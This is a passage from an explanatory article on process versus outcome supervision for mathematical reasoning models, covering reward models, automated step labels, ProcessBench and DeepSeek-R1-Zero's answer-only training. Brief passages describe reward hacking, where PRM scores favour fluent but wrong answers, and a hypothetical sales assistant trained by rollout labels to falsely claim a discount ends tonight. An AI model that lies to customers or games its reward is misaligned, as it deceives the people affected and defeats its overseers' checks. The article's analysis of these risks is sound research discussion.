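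### The same solutions with three kinds of label

The 5.8-point gap does not isolate the effect of the kind of supervision, because the PRM and ORM were trained on different solutions. The PRM's 75,000 solutions were mostly incorrect ones chosen to fool it. The ORM was trained on 100 randomly drawn solutions per problem, a set more than ten times as large with no overlap. Training the ORM on the PRM's dataset, PRM800K, would have been no fairer, since so few of those solutions are correct. Adding PRM800K to the ORM's random samples did not help. The ORM's labels also counted solutions with a right answer but a wrong step as correct.

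Running the comparison again with people would have cost too much, so Lightman and colleagues used the finished PRM as a synthetic labeller for much smaller models, which had taken about 200 times less computation to pretrain. A small generator wrote between 1 and 200 solutions per problem. The researchers then labelled each set in three ways and trained a small reward model on each version:

- The large PRM marked every step up to the first one it considered wrong.
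- The large PRM gave one verdict per solution, "correct" only if it accepted every step.
- A program compared the final answer with the key.

The small reward models were trained on the same solutions with different labels. When each model chose among 500 solutions, the one trained on step labels did best at every training set size. The one trained on the large PRM's overall verdicts came second, and the one trained on answer checks came last.

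Process supervision outperforms both outcome methods. The gap between the two outcome methods measures the harm from right answers reached by wrong steps, since the large PRM rejects many of those solutions and the answer check cannot. The gap between step labels and overall verdicts measures the benefit of showing where the large PRM detects the first mistake, since it grades the same solutions in both cases. Lightman and colleagues regard the overall verdicts as the more relevant baseline because they think MATH exaggerates the problem of right answers with wrong steps, but they invite readers to disagree.

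This experiment gives cleaner evidence than the headline result, but the synthetic labeller was trained on step labels and is related to the models it was used to train. Its step judgements may therefore be easier for those models to learn than the judgements of human labellers, who sometimes disagree with each other.

### Credit assignment

Lightman and colleagues explain the PRM's advantage in terms of credit assignment, the problem of working out which part of an attempt caused it to fail. An ORM has to infer which kinds of step are bad from many failed solutions, whereas a PRM is trained on labels that identify the bad steps.

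Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose 95% of the solutions to a problem fail, each has ten steps, and the first mistake is equally likely to fall on any of them. Information is measured in bits, where one bit is what a fair coin toss reveals. An outcome label then carries

−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits

which is very little, because "incorrect" was the expected verdict. Step labels also pick out one of ten positions in each failed solution. That adds 0.95 × log₂ 10 ≈ 3.16 bits, so a solution with step labels carries about twelve times as much information as one with an outcome label. If only half the solutions fail, the figures are 2.66 bits and 1 bit, and the ratio is less than three.

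If better credit assignment explains the PRM's advantage, that advantage should be largest on hard problems. The PRM scored highest in all five difficulty bands, including the easiest, where most solutions are right and an outcome label is fairly informative. Credit assignment probably explains part of the gain, but the PRM's greater resistance to misleading solutions also seems to matter.

### Choosing which solutions to label

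The researchers also used the synthetic labeller to estimate how much labelling careful selection saves. They trained a small PRM on one solution per problem and used it to score 1,000 more for each. They then built training sets in which 80% were the wrong-answer solutions it scored highest and 20% were the highest-scoring of the rest. Judging by the slopes of the fitted trend lines, this was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling randomly chosen solutions. If the same ratio held for human labels, 75,000 selected solutions would be as useful as about 195,000 random ones.

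OpenAI never tested that directly. The estimate comes from small models with free labels, and the selecting model was not retrained after each round, as it was when collecting PRM800K. When Lightman and colleagues tried retraining it in the small-model experiments, the process became unstable for reasons they could not find, and the results were no better.

Selection also depends on outcome labels, because the method finds wrong-answer solutions by checking them against an answer key. The labellers could see the correct answers too, so process supervision on MATH relied on the key throughout. A developer without one would lose the saving or need another way to find convincing failures.

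### Why 2022 and 2023 disagree

Lightman and colleagues used a stronger model than DeepMind did, harder problems and far more step labels, and they attribute the difference in results to the labels. Their small-scale experiment supports this. A PRM with few labelled solutions performed about as well as an ORM with many, and when both had many, the PRM performed better. The ORM had over 400 times as many labelled solutions as the PRM at DeepMind and about 16 times as many at OpenAI, assuming that the ORM's 100 samples per problem covered all 12,000 problems.

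The small models also did better with step labels, so the effect does not require a strong base model. Problem difficulty is harder to rule out as a cause, because OpenAI ran no comparison on grade-school questions. In the ProcessBench annotations, right answers with wrong steps were far more common on MATH than on grade-school questions, so an ORM starts with worse labels on MATH. More step labels and harder problems may both have contributed.

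### Testing the negative alignment tax

Lightman and colleagues wrote that process supervision "in fact incurs a negative alignment tax". OpenAI added the qualifier "at least in the math domain" in its announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023).

Jan Leike, a co-author of the study, had already divided the alignment tax into three kinds in a blog post, *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. His performance, development and time-to-deployment taxes roughly correspond to Kokotajlo's three kinds of competitiveness, and he counts payments for human feedback as part of the development tax. OpenAI's result shows a gain in performance but does not cover the development or time-to-deployment taxes.

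Lightman and colleagues did not test their selection choices at full scale because, they said, data collection was expensive. They published no price, but the labelling record for the 20! problem shows 4.6 minutes of work on a solution that failed at its third step. At that pace, 75,000 solutions would take about 5,800 hours, although one record is a weak basis for an average. A program produced the outcome labels without human labour. Yang and colleagues describe getting reliable step labels without exhaustive human annotation as the central challenge for PRMs, and much of the later research tries to replace the human labellers.

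Leike argued that most development costs do not grow with the size of the model, so a developer training a larger model can justify spending more on alignment. That argument would apply well to step labels if one set served many models. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training a 7-billion-parameter PRM on PRM800K and using it to choose among eight solutions from a different generator. Averaged over seven test sets, it picked a correct solution 64.9% of the time, compared with 66.2% for a majority vote. On MATH, the figures were 86.9% and 87.1%. The advantage OpenAI found also shrank when there were fewer solutions to choose from, so eight may be too few to show much. The same PRM was much better at finding the first wrong step than PRMs trained on two larger sets of machine-made labels, so the labels did transfer, but mostly for finding errors rather than for choosing solutions with correct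 final answers.

OpenAI also judged success only by final answers. The study reports no trace error, so it does not show whether the solutions chosen by the PRM had sounder reasoning than those chosen by the ORM. The safety half of the claim rests on argument and on DeepMind's earlier data. Later work suggests that an answer-only test may miss a real advantage. Zhang and colleagues compared an ORM and a PRM, each with 72 billion parameters, and found them nearly level in best-of-8, at 68.9% and 69.3%. On ProcessBench, where a judge has to locate the first mistake, the ORM scored 38.9 and the PRM 78.3. But a PRM does not guarantee sound reasoning. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, tree searches guided by a PRM did not significantly reduce the share of right answers with flawed reasoning.

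The generator was not trained on either reward model's scores. The 2023 gain comes from choosing among many finished solutions, so there is no gain when only one solution is generated per question. Leike proposed expressing a performance tax as the extra computation needed to make up for lost capability, and by his reckoning running best-of-2 on every query is a 100% tax. The comparison between OpenAI's two reward models is fair because both used up to 1,860 solutions per problem, but few products could generate that many for each query. Training the generator on the PRM's scores would avoid the need for so many solutions but introduce the risk of reward hacking. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that raw PRM scores can reward solutions that read fluently but are wrong.

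The unusual split of MATH is a smaller concern. To avoid overfitting on the 7,500 training problems, Lightman and colleagues moved 4,500 of the 5,000 test problems into training and tested on a random 500. This makes the 78.2% hard to compare with earlier results on the full test set, but it matters less for comparing the PRM with the ORM, since both were tested on the same 500 problems. Some of those problems had probably also appeared in GPT-4's pretraining data. The researchers expected this to inflate all methods' scores about equally, and the results on exams from after the data cutoff support that expectation, since the PRM led by more there.

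The 2023 evidence therefore supports the view that process supervision outperforms outcome supervision at choosing among many solutions to mathematics problems when step labels are plentiful. Lightman and colleagues said it was unknown how far the results would generalise beyond mathematics. The relative cost could also differ in other fields. Outcome labels are cheap in mathematics because a program can check the answers. Where no program can, someone has to read the solution to give even an outcome label, and by Lightman and colleagues' reasoning, marking the first mistake would then cost about the same.

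## Step labels made by machine from final answers

OpenAI relied on people to judge the steps of 75,000 solutions. In late 2023, researchers began making step labels using only the answer key. A program can't tell whether a step is valid, so it has a model finish the solution from that step many times and counts how often the final answer is correct.

### Scoring a step by where it leads

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To label step 3 of a solution, they gave the problem and the first three steps to a model they called the completer, which wrote eight continuations. A program compared the eight final answers with the key. The step's soft label was the fraction that matched, so six matches gave 0.75. Its hard label was 1 if any answer matched and 0 if none did. The researchers trained their PRM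 on the hard labels, which fitted more easily into ordinary language-model training.

The method replaces human annotators with computation. Wang and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems. If those solutions averaged six steps each, the completer generated about 21 million continuations. Wang and colleagues list the amount of computation as a limitation, though they believe it still costs far less than human annotation.

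They trained an ORM on the same solutions, then used each reward model to choose one of 256 attempts at each problem. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Model writing the solutions | GSM8K: majority vote | GSM8K: ORM | GSM8K: PRM | MATH: majority vote | MATH: ORM | MATH: PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 70B | 88.0 | 91.8 | 93.2 | 39.4 | 40.4 | 44.5 |
| Llemma, 34B | 82.6 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 44.2 | 43.7 | 46.0 |
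| DeepSeek, 67B | 88.2 | 92.6 | 93.3 | 45.4 | 45.3 | 47.0 |

The PRM beat the ORM in all six comparisons, by 0.7 to 1.4 points on the grade-school problems and by 1.7 to 4.1 on the competition problems. This is a fairer test than OpenAI's headline comparison because it used the same solutions for both models. It still isn't entirely fair, because the PRM's labels required eight extra answer checks for every step, while the ORM's required one check per solution.

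Wang and colleagues also used the PRM for training, with a reward after every step. This raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, answering once per question, from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Training on the ORM's scores raised it to 81.8% and 31.3%. After the PRM training, however, the PRM did worse than a majority vote at choosing among 256 of the model's solutions on MATH, with 41.1% correct compared with 42.3%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the PRM had become too weak to evaluate the improved model.

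Wang and colleagues found that a PRM trained on their machine labels was better at choosing MATH answers than one trained on PRM800K, OpenAI's human-labelled dataset. They attribute this to their dataset being four times larger and to PRM800K containing solutions by GPT-4, which look different from those of the open models being judged. Neither reason implies that the individual machine labels were better.

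### Finding the first error by binary search

Completing a solution eight times from every step takes more computation than necessary if the aim is only to find the first mistake. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind paper, introduced OmegaPRM, a method that takes less computation. It starts by generating completions from the middle of the solution. If any of them reaches the right answer, the method treats the first half as correct and searches the second half. Otherwise, it searches the first half.

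Suppose an eight-step solution first goes wrong at step 7. Two of eight rollouts from step 4 succeed, so the search moves to step 6, where four succeed, and then to step 7, where none do. This takes 24 rollouts, compared with 64 for testing every step. For a solution of M steps with k rollouts at each point tested, the number of rollouts falls from about k × M to about k × log₂ M.

OmegaPRM also keeps its rollouts and searches them for errors in turn. It favours wrong-answer rollouts that began from a promising position, by the same reasoning that led OpenAI to show its labellers convincing failures. Each rollout gets a priority of

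0.5^(1 − s) × 0.9^(length / 500)

where s is the success rate at its starting point and length is in tokens. A 500-token rollout from a point with seven successes in eight gets about 0.83, and one from a point with a single success gets about 0.49. A further bonus goes to starting points that the search has rarely visited.

OmegaPRM produced 15 million training examples with the same computation that produced 200,000 by labelling every step. Luo and colleagues report that a PRM trained on 1.5 million of the OmegaPRM examples raised Gemini Pro from 51% to 69.4% on the 500 MATH test problems. Most of that gain came from sampling more solutions, since a majority vote over 64 solutions already reached 67.2%. When PRM scores weighted the vote in the same way, a PRM trained on human labels reached 67.6% and one trained on the Math-Shepherd labels reached 67.2%. OmegaPRM's lead over human labels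 was nine problems in 500 with Gemini Pro and five with the open model Gemma 2. Luo and colleagues did not test an ORM, so their comparison doesn't show what the step labels added to answer labels.

### How a wrong step gets a good label

Both methods assume that only sound steps can lead to the right answer. The greengrocer's problem shows how this assumption fails. She has 2 boxes, each with 2 bags of 5 apples, and sells 3 apples, leaving 17. The table shows three possible first steps, with invented rollout counts.

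| First step | Valid? | Rollouts that reach 17 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 boxes of 2 bags make 2 × 2 = 4 bags | yes | 8 of 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 boxes and 2 bags make 2 + 2 = 4 bags | no | 8 of 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 boxes of 2 bags make 5 bags | no | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 |

In the last row, one continuation corrects two times two to four, starts again and gets 17, which is enough for a hard label of "correct". The middle row is worse because the bad method happens to give the right number. No continuation has to correct anything, so even the soft label is perfect.

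Labels can also be wrong in the other direction. On a hard problem, a weak completer may fail all eight times after a perfectly good step, and the step then gets a 0. If each continuation reaches the right answer with probability p, the chance that a step gets a hard label of "correct" from N rollouts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With p = 0.1, this is 34% for four rollouts and 57% for eight. The formula is the same whether the step is a mistake that the completer sometimes corrects or a correct step from which it seldom reaches the right answer. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) uses this model and shows that a positive label is more reliable when more of its rollouts succeed.

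The formula also helps explain a result in *Math-Shepherd*. Wang and colleagues labelled 160 steps from GSM8K by hand and found that hard labels from four rollouts matched the hand labels 86% of the time. Agreement fell with more rollouts, which they attribute to false positives.

One of the paper's showcase examples seems to contain such an error. A Hungarian exam question concerns an arithmetic sequence whose first term is 18 and whose first six terms have the same sum as its first seven. The thirteenth term is −18, and the PRM picked a solution that gives this value. But the solution, as printed, gives the sum of the first six terms as 108 + 30d, where d is the common difference, and the correct sum is 108 + 15d. The PRM gave this step a score of 0.85. The error would cancel out if the solver then added the seventh term to get the sum of the first seven.

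*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured how common the two kinds of labeling error are by running rollouts on ProcessBench solutions, where experts had marked the first mistake. When a completer seldom solved a problem, its labels tended to put the first mistake too early. A strong completer often repaired the first mistake, so its labels flagged an error only after several more mistakes. For the stronger of the models the paper describes, these late labels were concentrated on problems it usually solved. In Wang and colleagues' grade-school test, labels from larger completers agreed better with the hand labels, so a better completer reduces early labels but can add late ones.

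### Good at choosing answers, poor at finding mistakes

OmegaPRM and Math-Shepherd both did well at choosing final answers. Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team built ProcessBench and found that PRMs trained on machine labels generalised poorly to problems harder than GSM8K and MATH. Ordinary language models asked to criticise a solution did better, as did a PRM trained on OpenAI's human labels.

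The Qwen team then trained 7-billion-parameter PRMs on labels from different sources. The best-of-8 column in the table below gives average accuracy on seven tests. Majority voting averages 66.2% on the same tests. The ProcessBench score is the harmonic mean of a PRM's success rates on flawed and on sound solutions.

| Source of step labels | Training examples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench score |
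|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Rollouts (Qwen's own data) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| A 72B language model judging each step | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human labellers (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The four PRMs score within 1.6 points of each other at choosing answers, and none beats a majority vote. On ProcessBench, the PRM trained on human labels scores at least 10 points higher than the others, despite having the least training data. Its lead is largest on Olympiad-level problems, although the human labels cover only MATH. On the hardest of the four problem sets, the PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd data accepted 95% of the error-free solutions but found the first mistake in only 4% of the flawed ones.

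For safety, the most relevant ProcessBench cases are the 521 solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step, because checking the final answer would not catch these errors. On average over the four problem sets, a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout-based labels found the wrong step in 3.8% of these solutions. A PRM trained from the same base model on human labels found it in 38.2%, which is much better but still not good.

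Zhang and colleagues argue that best-of-N hides this weakness because it counts only final answers. A PRM loses marks when it correctly rejects a solution with a right answer and bad reasoning, so tuning PRMs for this test pushes them towards judging answers. Four of the open PRMs that the Qwen team examined, including Math-Shepherd's, behaved much like ORMs. Each gave its lowest score to the last step, where the answer usually is, in more than 40% of solutions.

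The two kinds of score also combine differently. OpenAI multiplied the step scores, which makes sense if each is the probability that one step is valid. A rollout score already includes the risk of later errors, so multiplying rollout scores counts the same risk more than once. If a sound three-step solution has a 0.75 chance of success after each step, the product is 0.42. Zhang and colleagues found that the last step's score alone worked best for PRMs trained on rollouts, while the product or the minimum worked best for those trained on human or model judgements.

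ProcessBench's labels are also uncertain. Its expert annotators hesitated over the hard problems, so Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions. In the hardest set, the first three annotators all agreed on only 48% of the flawed solutions included in the benchmark. This noise affects every PRM's score, but it is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference on solutions with right answers and wrong steps.

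### Repairing the labels

Zhang and colleagues tried every threshold for the number of successes required out of eight, and performance on both best-of-8 and ProcessBench got worse as the threshold rose. A higher threshold should exclude more lucky recoveries, but it probably also rejects sound steps on problems that the completer rarely solves.

Combining rollouts with a judge gave better results. A 72-billion-parameter language model checked each solution step by step, and the solution was kept only if the judge and the rollouts agreed on where the first error was. This discarded about 60% of the data, yet the PRM trained on the rest matched one trained on all the judge's labels. With more data, the same filter produced a 7-billion-parameter PRM that scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and 67.6% in best-of-8, where it finally beat the majority vote.

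Ding and colleagues corrected for the completer's ability without using an outside judge. They divided the success rate of rollouts after a step by the rate at which the completer solved the problem from scratch, capping the result at 1. If two of eight rollouts succeed after a step, the label is 1 when the completer also solves the whole problem a quarter of the time, since the step has done no damage, and 0.33 when it solves the problem three times in four. They applied these softer labels only near the apparent first error, since rollouts often place it slightly late.

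Together with other changes, this raised the ProcessBench score from 19.9 to 59.1 and used 6% of the computation. Much of the saving came from running rollouts only on solutions with wrong answers. Labelling every step of a ten-step solution takes 80 rollouts, so for problems that the model usually solved, Ding and colleagues assumed that every step was correct in solutions with right answers. They found few errors in those solutions, but this shortcut relies on the final answer even more than the rollouts do.

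*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) uses a language model to check each successful rollout for recoveries. If a later step explicitly corrects the step under review, the rollout counts as a failure for that step. In the greengrocer's problem, this would fix the label for "5 bags" but leave the label for "2 + 2" unchanged, because no continuation revises that step.

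*Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model with two outputs. One estimates whether the steps so far are correct and is trained on another language model's judgements. The other estimates the chance of eventual success. Choosing answers by the sum of the two outputs worked better than using either alone. With a 7-billion-parameter generator, the sum gave an average accuracy of 68.3%, compared with 66.3% for a PRM trained on either kind of label and 64.7% for an ORM.

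Steps can also be checked without predicting success. In *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving*, Zhou and Zhang (2025) had one language model translate each solution into a formal language and a second test each statement with a computer algebra system and a logic solver. The method needs no training or step labels, and it scored 74.1 on ProcessBench, compared with 78.3 for Qwen's 72-billion-parameter PRM. It depends on accurate translation, and few subjects outside mathematics have equivalent tools.

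Labels still limit performance in newer work. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, a PRM trained on pseudo-labels (labels inferred by machine) scored very low on ProcessBench, and Qwen's older PRM, trained on a large set of step labels, still outperformed the paper's new method overall.

### Whether answers contain enough information

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a learner can recover the reward for each step from the total. When those conditions hold, there is less reason to collect step labels of any kind. In the paper's setting, an attempt has H steps, each step earns a reward, and outcome data record only the sum of those rewards.

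Totals can reveal step rewards when the same steps appear in different combinations. Suppose that step x followed by step y earns 0.9 in total, and step x′ followed by the same y earns 0.4. Then x is worth 0.5 more than x′, although nobody scored either of them. The learner does this on a large scale, choosing the reward function whose sums best fit the recorded totals. The main bound is

|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≲ H^(3/2) × √( C × log(|R|/δ) / n )

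J(π) is the true average total reward of a model π, and Ĵ(π) is the average computed from the learned step rewards; n is the number of recorded attempts, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the small probability that the bound fails. The sign ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor".

The coverage term, C, is the largest ratio between how often π takes some action in some situation and how often the model that produced the data took it. If the data never include an action that π takes, C is infinite and the bound is useless. Otherwise, quadrupling the number of attempts halves the error. If the number of steps doubles, keeping the same bound takes at most eight times as many attempts. The amount of data needed to learn from step rewards also grows with C, so outcome supervision increases the data needed by only a factor polynomial in H.

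Earlier analyses compared the probabilities of whole attempts, which suggested that outcome supervision might need exponentially more data as attempts get longer. If π is twice as likely as the data model to take each of ten actions, the whole attempt can be 1,024 times as likely under π. Jia and colleagues show that the analysis needs only the ratio at each step, which is 2 in this example. They infer that any advantage of process supervision in experiments probably comes from the training algorithms, not from a shortage of information in outcome data.

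That inference is weaker for language models. The step-level ratio stays small when different attempts pass through the same situations, but a language model's situation is usually the entire text so far, which few attempts share. Jia and colleagues acknowledge, in discussing a related training method, that the step-level ratio then becomes essentially the ratio for whole attempts. Their theorem also covers only data collected in advance, and a method can be "no harder" in its sense while needing ten times as many labels, a gap large enough to matter in practice.

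The definition of the total limits what the theorem means for safety. If the total is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, one valid set of step rewards gives 0 to every line of reasoning and 1 to a correct final answer. The learned rewards let a developer predict how often a model will answer correctly, but the theorem does not guarantee that the model's steps are sound. To guarantee that, the total would have to measure soundness, and someone would have to judge the steps to calculate it.

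Jia and colleagues also found a flaw in using rollout success rates as step rewards. Suppose a solver can open a problem in two ways. After the easy opening, every continuation succeeds 60% of the time. After the hard opening, one continuation always succeeds, but the model that runs the rollouts finds it only one time in ten. If each step's reward is its success rate, the rewards add up to 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 for the easy route and 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 for the hard route done properly. Training would therefore favour the easy route, even though the hard route done properly always succeeds.

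The remedy is to reward each step by the change in the success rate, known as the advantage. If the rollout model picks each opening half the time, it succeeds 35% of the time from the start. The easy route now earns 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 and the hard route earns −0.25 + 0.9 = 0.65, which is the right order. Jia and colleagues prove that this works for the advantage of any rollout model, if the estimates are accurate. Rewarding the advantage leads to right answers more reliably, but it doesn't affect whether the steps are honest or valid.

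### What a forecast cannot replace

A human label records whether a step is acceptable, while a rollout label estimates whether a particular model will succeed after taking it. The two labels differ when an unacceptable step helps the model succeed, which Uesato and colleagues warned could happen outside mathematics.

Suppose a company trains a sales assistant and counts a purchase as the correct outcome. In one conversation, the assistant falsely tells a customer that the discount ends tonight. If seven of eight rollouts from that point end in a sale, the step gets a label of 0.875, though a person reading the conversation would reject it. Process supervision with rollout labels would teach the assistant to lie, and more precisely than outcome supervision would, because the labels mark the lie itself as useful.

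Rollout labels are a form of the consequence-based approval that Farquhar and colleagues rule out, so the safety argument for process supervision doesn't apply to them, even though the reward model still scores every step. They also lose the advantage that Ought saw in process supervision for tasks with no measurable outcome. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that OmegaPRM needs questions with known answers and would have to be adapted for open-ended tasks.

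The steps also don't have to be units that a person could review. OmegaPRM divides a solution into about 16 pieces by length, because Luo and colleagues suspected that a PRM doesn't need meaningful steps. It is possible to estimate the chance of a correct final answer from the middle of a sentence, but usually not to judge whether the reasoning is valid.

The Qwen team's filter stays closer to the original idea of process supervision. It accepts a solution into the training data only when the judge and the rollouts agree, so a step that leads to the right answer does not count as correct unless the judge also labels it valid. But no human checks the steps, and the judge is a language model that scored only 61.2 on ProcessBench.

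## DeepSeek-R1 and training on final answers alone

The methods in the last section use an answer key to score every step. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that rewarding only the checked answer, without step scores, could still produce a very strong reasoning model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by outcome-rewarded reinforcement learning alone, starting from a base model that had only learned to predict text. R1, the more polished model, also went through stages of imitation and learned from other rewards. Only R1-Zero learned from final answers alone, although people often say that R1 did.

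### The reward and the questions

The base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek gave it no worked solutions to imitate, but used a short template to instruct it to write its reasoning and then its answer, each between its own markers. The template included no instruction to reflect and no recommended method, because DeepSeek wanted to see what the training would produce without them.

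The reward came from two rules. The accuracy rule rewarded correct results. On a mathematics problem, the model had to put its final answer in a set format, and a program gave 1 if it matched the reference and 0 if it did not. On a programming problem, the code had to pass test cases. The format rule rewarded the model for keeping its reasoning between the markers. Neither rule depended on whether the reasoning was valid. Some later recipes are even simpler. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), for example, drops the format reward because it can hinder exploration.

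DeepSeek chose questions that a program could grade: 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 from programming contests, 8,000 on fixing bugs, 22,000 multiple-choice questions in science and 15,000 logic puzzles. It left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. The science questions have four to eight options, so a random guess with no valid reasoning still earns the full reward between an eighth and a quarter of the time.

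### Sixteen attempts and one score each

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which it had introduced a year earlier in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). This is the method, described at the start, that compares attempts at the same problem with one another. R1-Zero wrote 16 attempts at each question. Suppose 4 of them are correct, and leave the format reward aside:

mean = 4 / 16 = 0.25

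standard deviation = √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433

correct attempt: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73

wrong attempt: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58

Training makes the four correct attempts more probable and the twelve wrong ones less probable, using weights that sum to zero. A correct attempt gets more weight when fewer attempts succeed. If only one of the sixteen is correct, it gets +3.87 and each of the others gets −0.26.

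If all 16 attempts at a question are right, or all are wrong, they get the same reward, and comparing them gives no training signal. *Reasoning Curriculum* filters out such groups. When a model solves a hard question only 1% of the time, the chance that 16 attempts include a success is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%, so about 85% of groups use computation without contributing to training. Step labels could in principle still distinguish an attempt that went wrong in its last line from one that was nonsense throughout.

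Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. In the greengrocer's problem, attempt A adds boxes to bags but reaches 17 by luck, so its bad first step gets +1.73. The two sound steps in attempt B get −0.58 because a subtraction error follows them. Multiple-choice questions make this problem worse. A model that guesses among four options will get 4 of 16 right on average, as in the example, and whatever reasoning it wrote before each lucky guess gets +1.73.

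Training can still work because these errors tend to average out. Suppose eight of the 16 attempts open with step X, including all four correct ones, and the other eight open with step Y. The credit for X adds up to 4 × 1.73 − 4 × 0.58 = +4.6, and the credit for Y to 8 × −0.58 = −4.6. X becomes more common because it leads to right answers more often, although nobody has judged either step. Rollout labels also measure how often a step leads to right answers, but GRPO gets this information from attempts that the training needs anyway. Like rollout labels, GRPO doesn't penalize a wrong step that does no harm to the answer.

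GRPO limits how far one group of attempts can move the model. For each attempt, training tries to increase

min( ratio × A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A ) − β × KL

where A is the advantage and the ratio compares how probable the attempt is under the updated model with how probable it was under the model that wrote it. If ε were 0.2, a correct attempt would stop earning credit once it had become 20% more probable. The last term, weighted by β, penalises the model for drifting away from a reference copy of itself. DeepSeek replaced that copy with a newer one from time to time, since R1-Zero trained for thousands of steps and had to be free to change a lot.

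The older standard algorithm, PPO, also trains a critic, a second model that is usually as large as the first and forecasts the reward from a partial attempt. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers therefore often run it with far more attempts per question than other methods. DeepSeek objected to critics because of their size, and also because a long chain of thought often revises or contradicts what came before, which makes it harder to forecast the result from the middle. When DeepSeek compared the algorithms on MATH with a smaller model, PPO at its usual setting did considerably worse than GRPO. It came close only after DeepSeek tuned it to depend more on the actual result and less on the critic's intermediate forecasts.

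### What R1-Zero could do

The main test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. R1-Zero's accuracy on a single attempt was 15.6% at the start of training and rose to 77.9%, according to the revised version of the paper. The first version gave the final figure as 71.0%. The table compares R1-Zero with R1 and with DeepSeek-V3, a conventional chat model that DeepSeek built from the same base.

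| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| MATH, 500 problems | 90.2% | 95.9% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (doctoral-level science) | 59.1% | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 1,134 | 1,444 | 2,029 |
| Aider (editing code) | 49.6% | 12.2% | 53.3% |
| IFEval (following format instructions) | 86.1% | 46.6% | 83.3% |
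| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests, win rate) | 70.0% | 24.7% | 87.6% |

R1-Zero made its largest gains on the kinds of problem it had trained on, such as contest mathematics. It also matched or beat DeepSeek-V3 on several general tests, scoring 88.8% against 88.5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 82.3% against 73.3% on FRAMES, which tests reasoning over long documents. It did much worse than V3 at editing code, following format instructions and answering general requests. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, it scored below its base model's 58.6%. In principle, outcome supervision looked weakest in the range of tasks it could handle, and these scores only partly confirm that. R1-Zero mostly did well on questions with definite answers, and did worse where the form of the response mattered or no single answer was right. The later stages of R1's training had to correct these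 weaknesses.

OpenAI used the same 500 MATH problems in 2023, when its PRM picked a correct solution 78.2% of the time from up to 1,860 candidates per problem. R1-Zero scored 95.9% with a single attempt at each. DeepSeek-V3 already scored 90.2% without any long reasoning, so most of the improvement between 2023 and 2025 came from better base models and conventional training rather than from outcome supervision.

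R1-Zero's average response grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, without the model being told to write more. It also began to check its own work. Three experts listed words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", and DeepSeek counted them throughout training. The count rose five- to sevenfold, though longer responses alone would account for some of that. The word "wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. In one example, an intermediate version of the model is solving an equation with nested square roots when it writes "Wait, wait. Wait." and starts to re-examine its work.

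The best argument for not supervising the steps is that no annotator had to identify self-checking as a good step or decide how to score a line that abandons the previous ten. DeepSeek argues that training on human demonstrations risks confining models to human patterns of reasoning. A judge who gave credit only for steps that make progress might well have discouraged some of the backtracking.

The method did not work with every base model. DeepSeek first tried models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and neither improved meaningfully on AIME. Their responses tended to become repetitive as they grew longer. Models with 32 billion or more parameters did improve. The size threshold isn't sharp, because a different 7-billion-parameter model, already specialised in mathematics, reached 22.3% on AIME 2024 after the same kind of training, compared with 7.9% for its conventionally trained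 counterpart.

Smaller models did better with imitation than with reinforcement learning on final answers. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model both ways. It scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning on checked answers and 72.6% after imitating about 800,000 examples prepared with R1's help. Uesato and colleagues would class this imitation as process supervision. But DeepSeek selected the reasoning examples by checking their final answers and filtering out unreadable text, so if R1 reached a right answer through a wrong step, the smaller model learned the wrong step too.

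### The price of the training

DeepSeek later published what the computation cost, assuming a rental price of $2 an hour for each of its Nvidia H800 processors.

| Stage | Processor hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating data for imitation | 5,000 | $10,000 |
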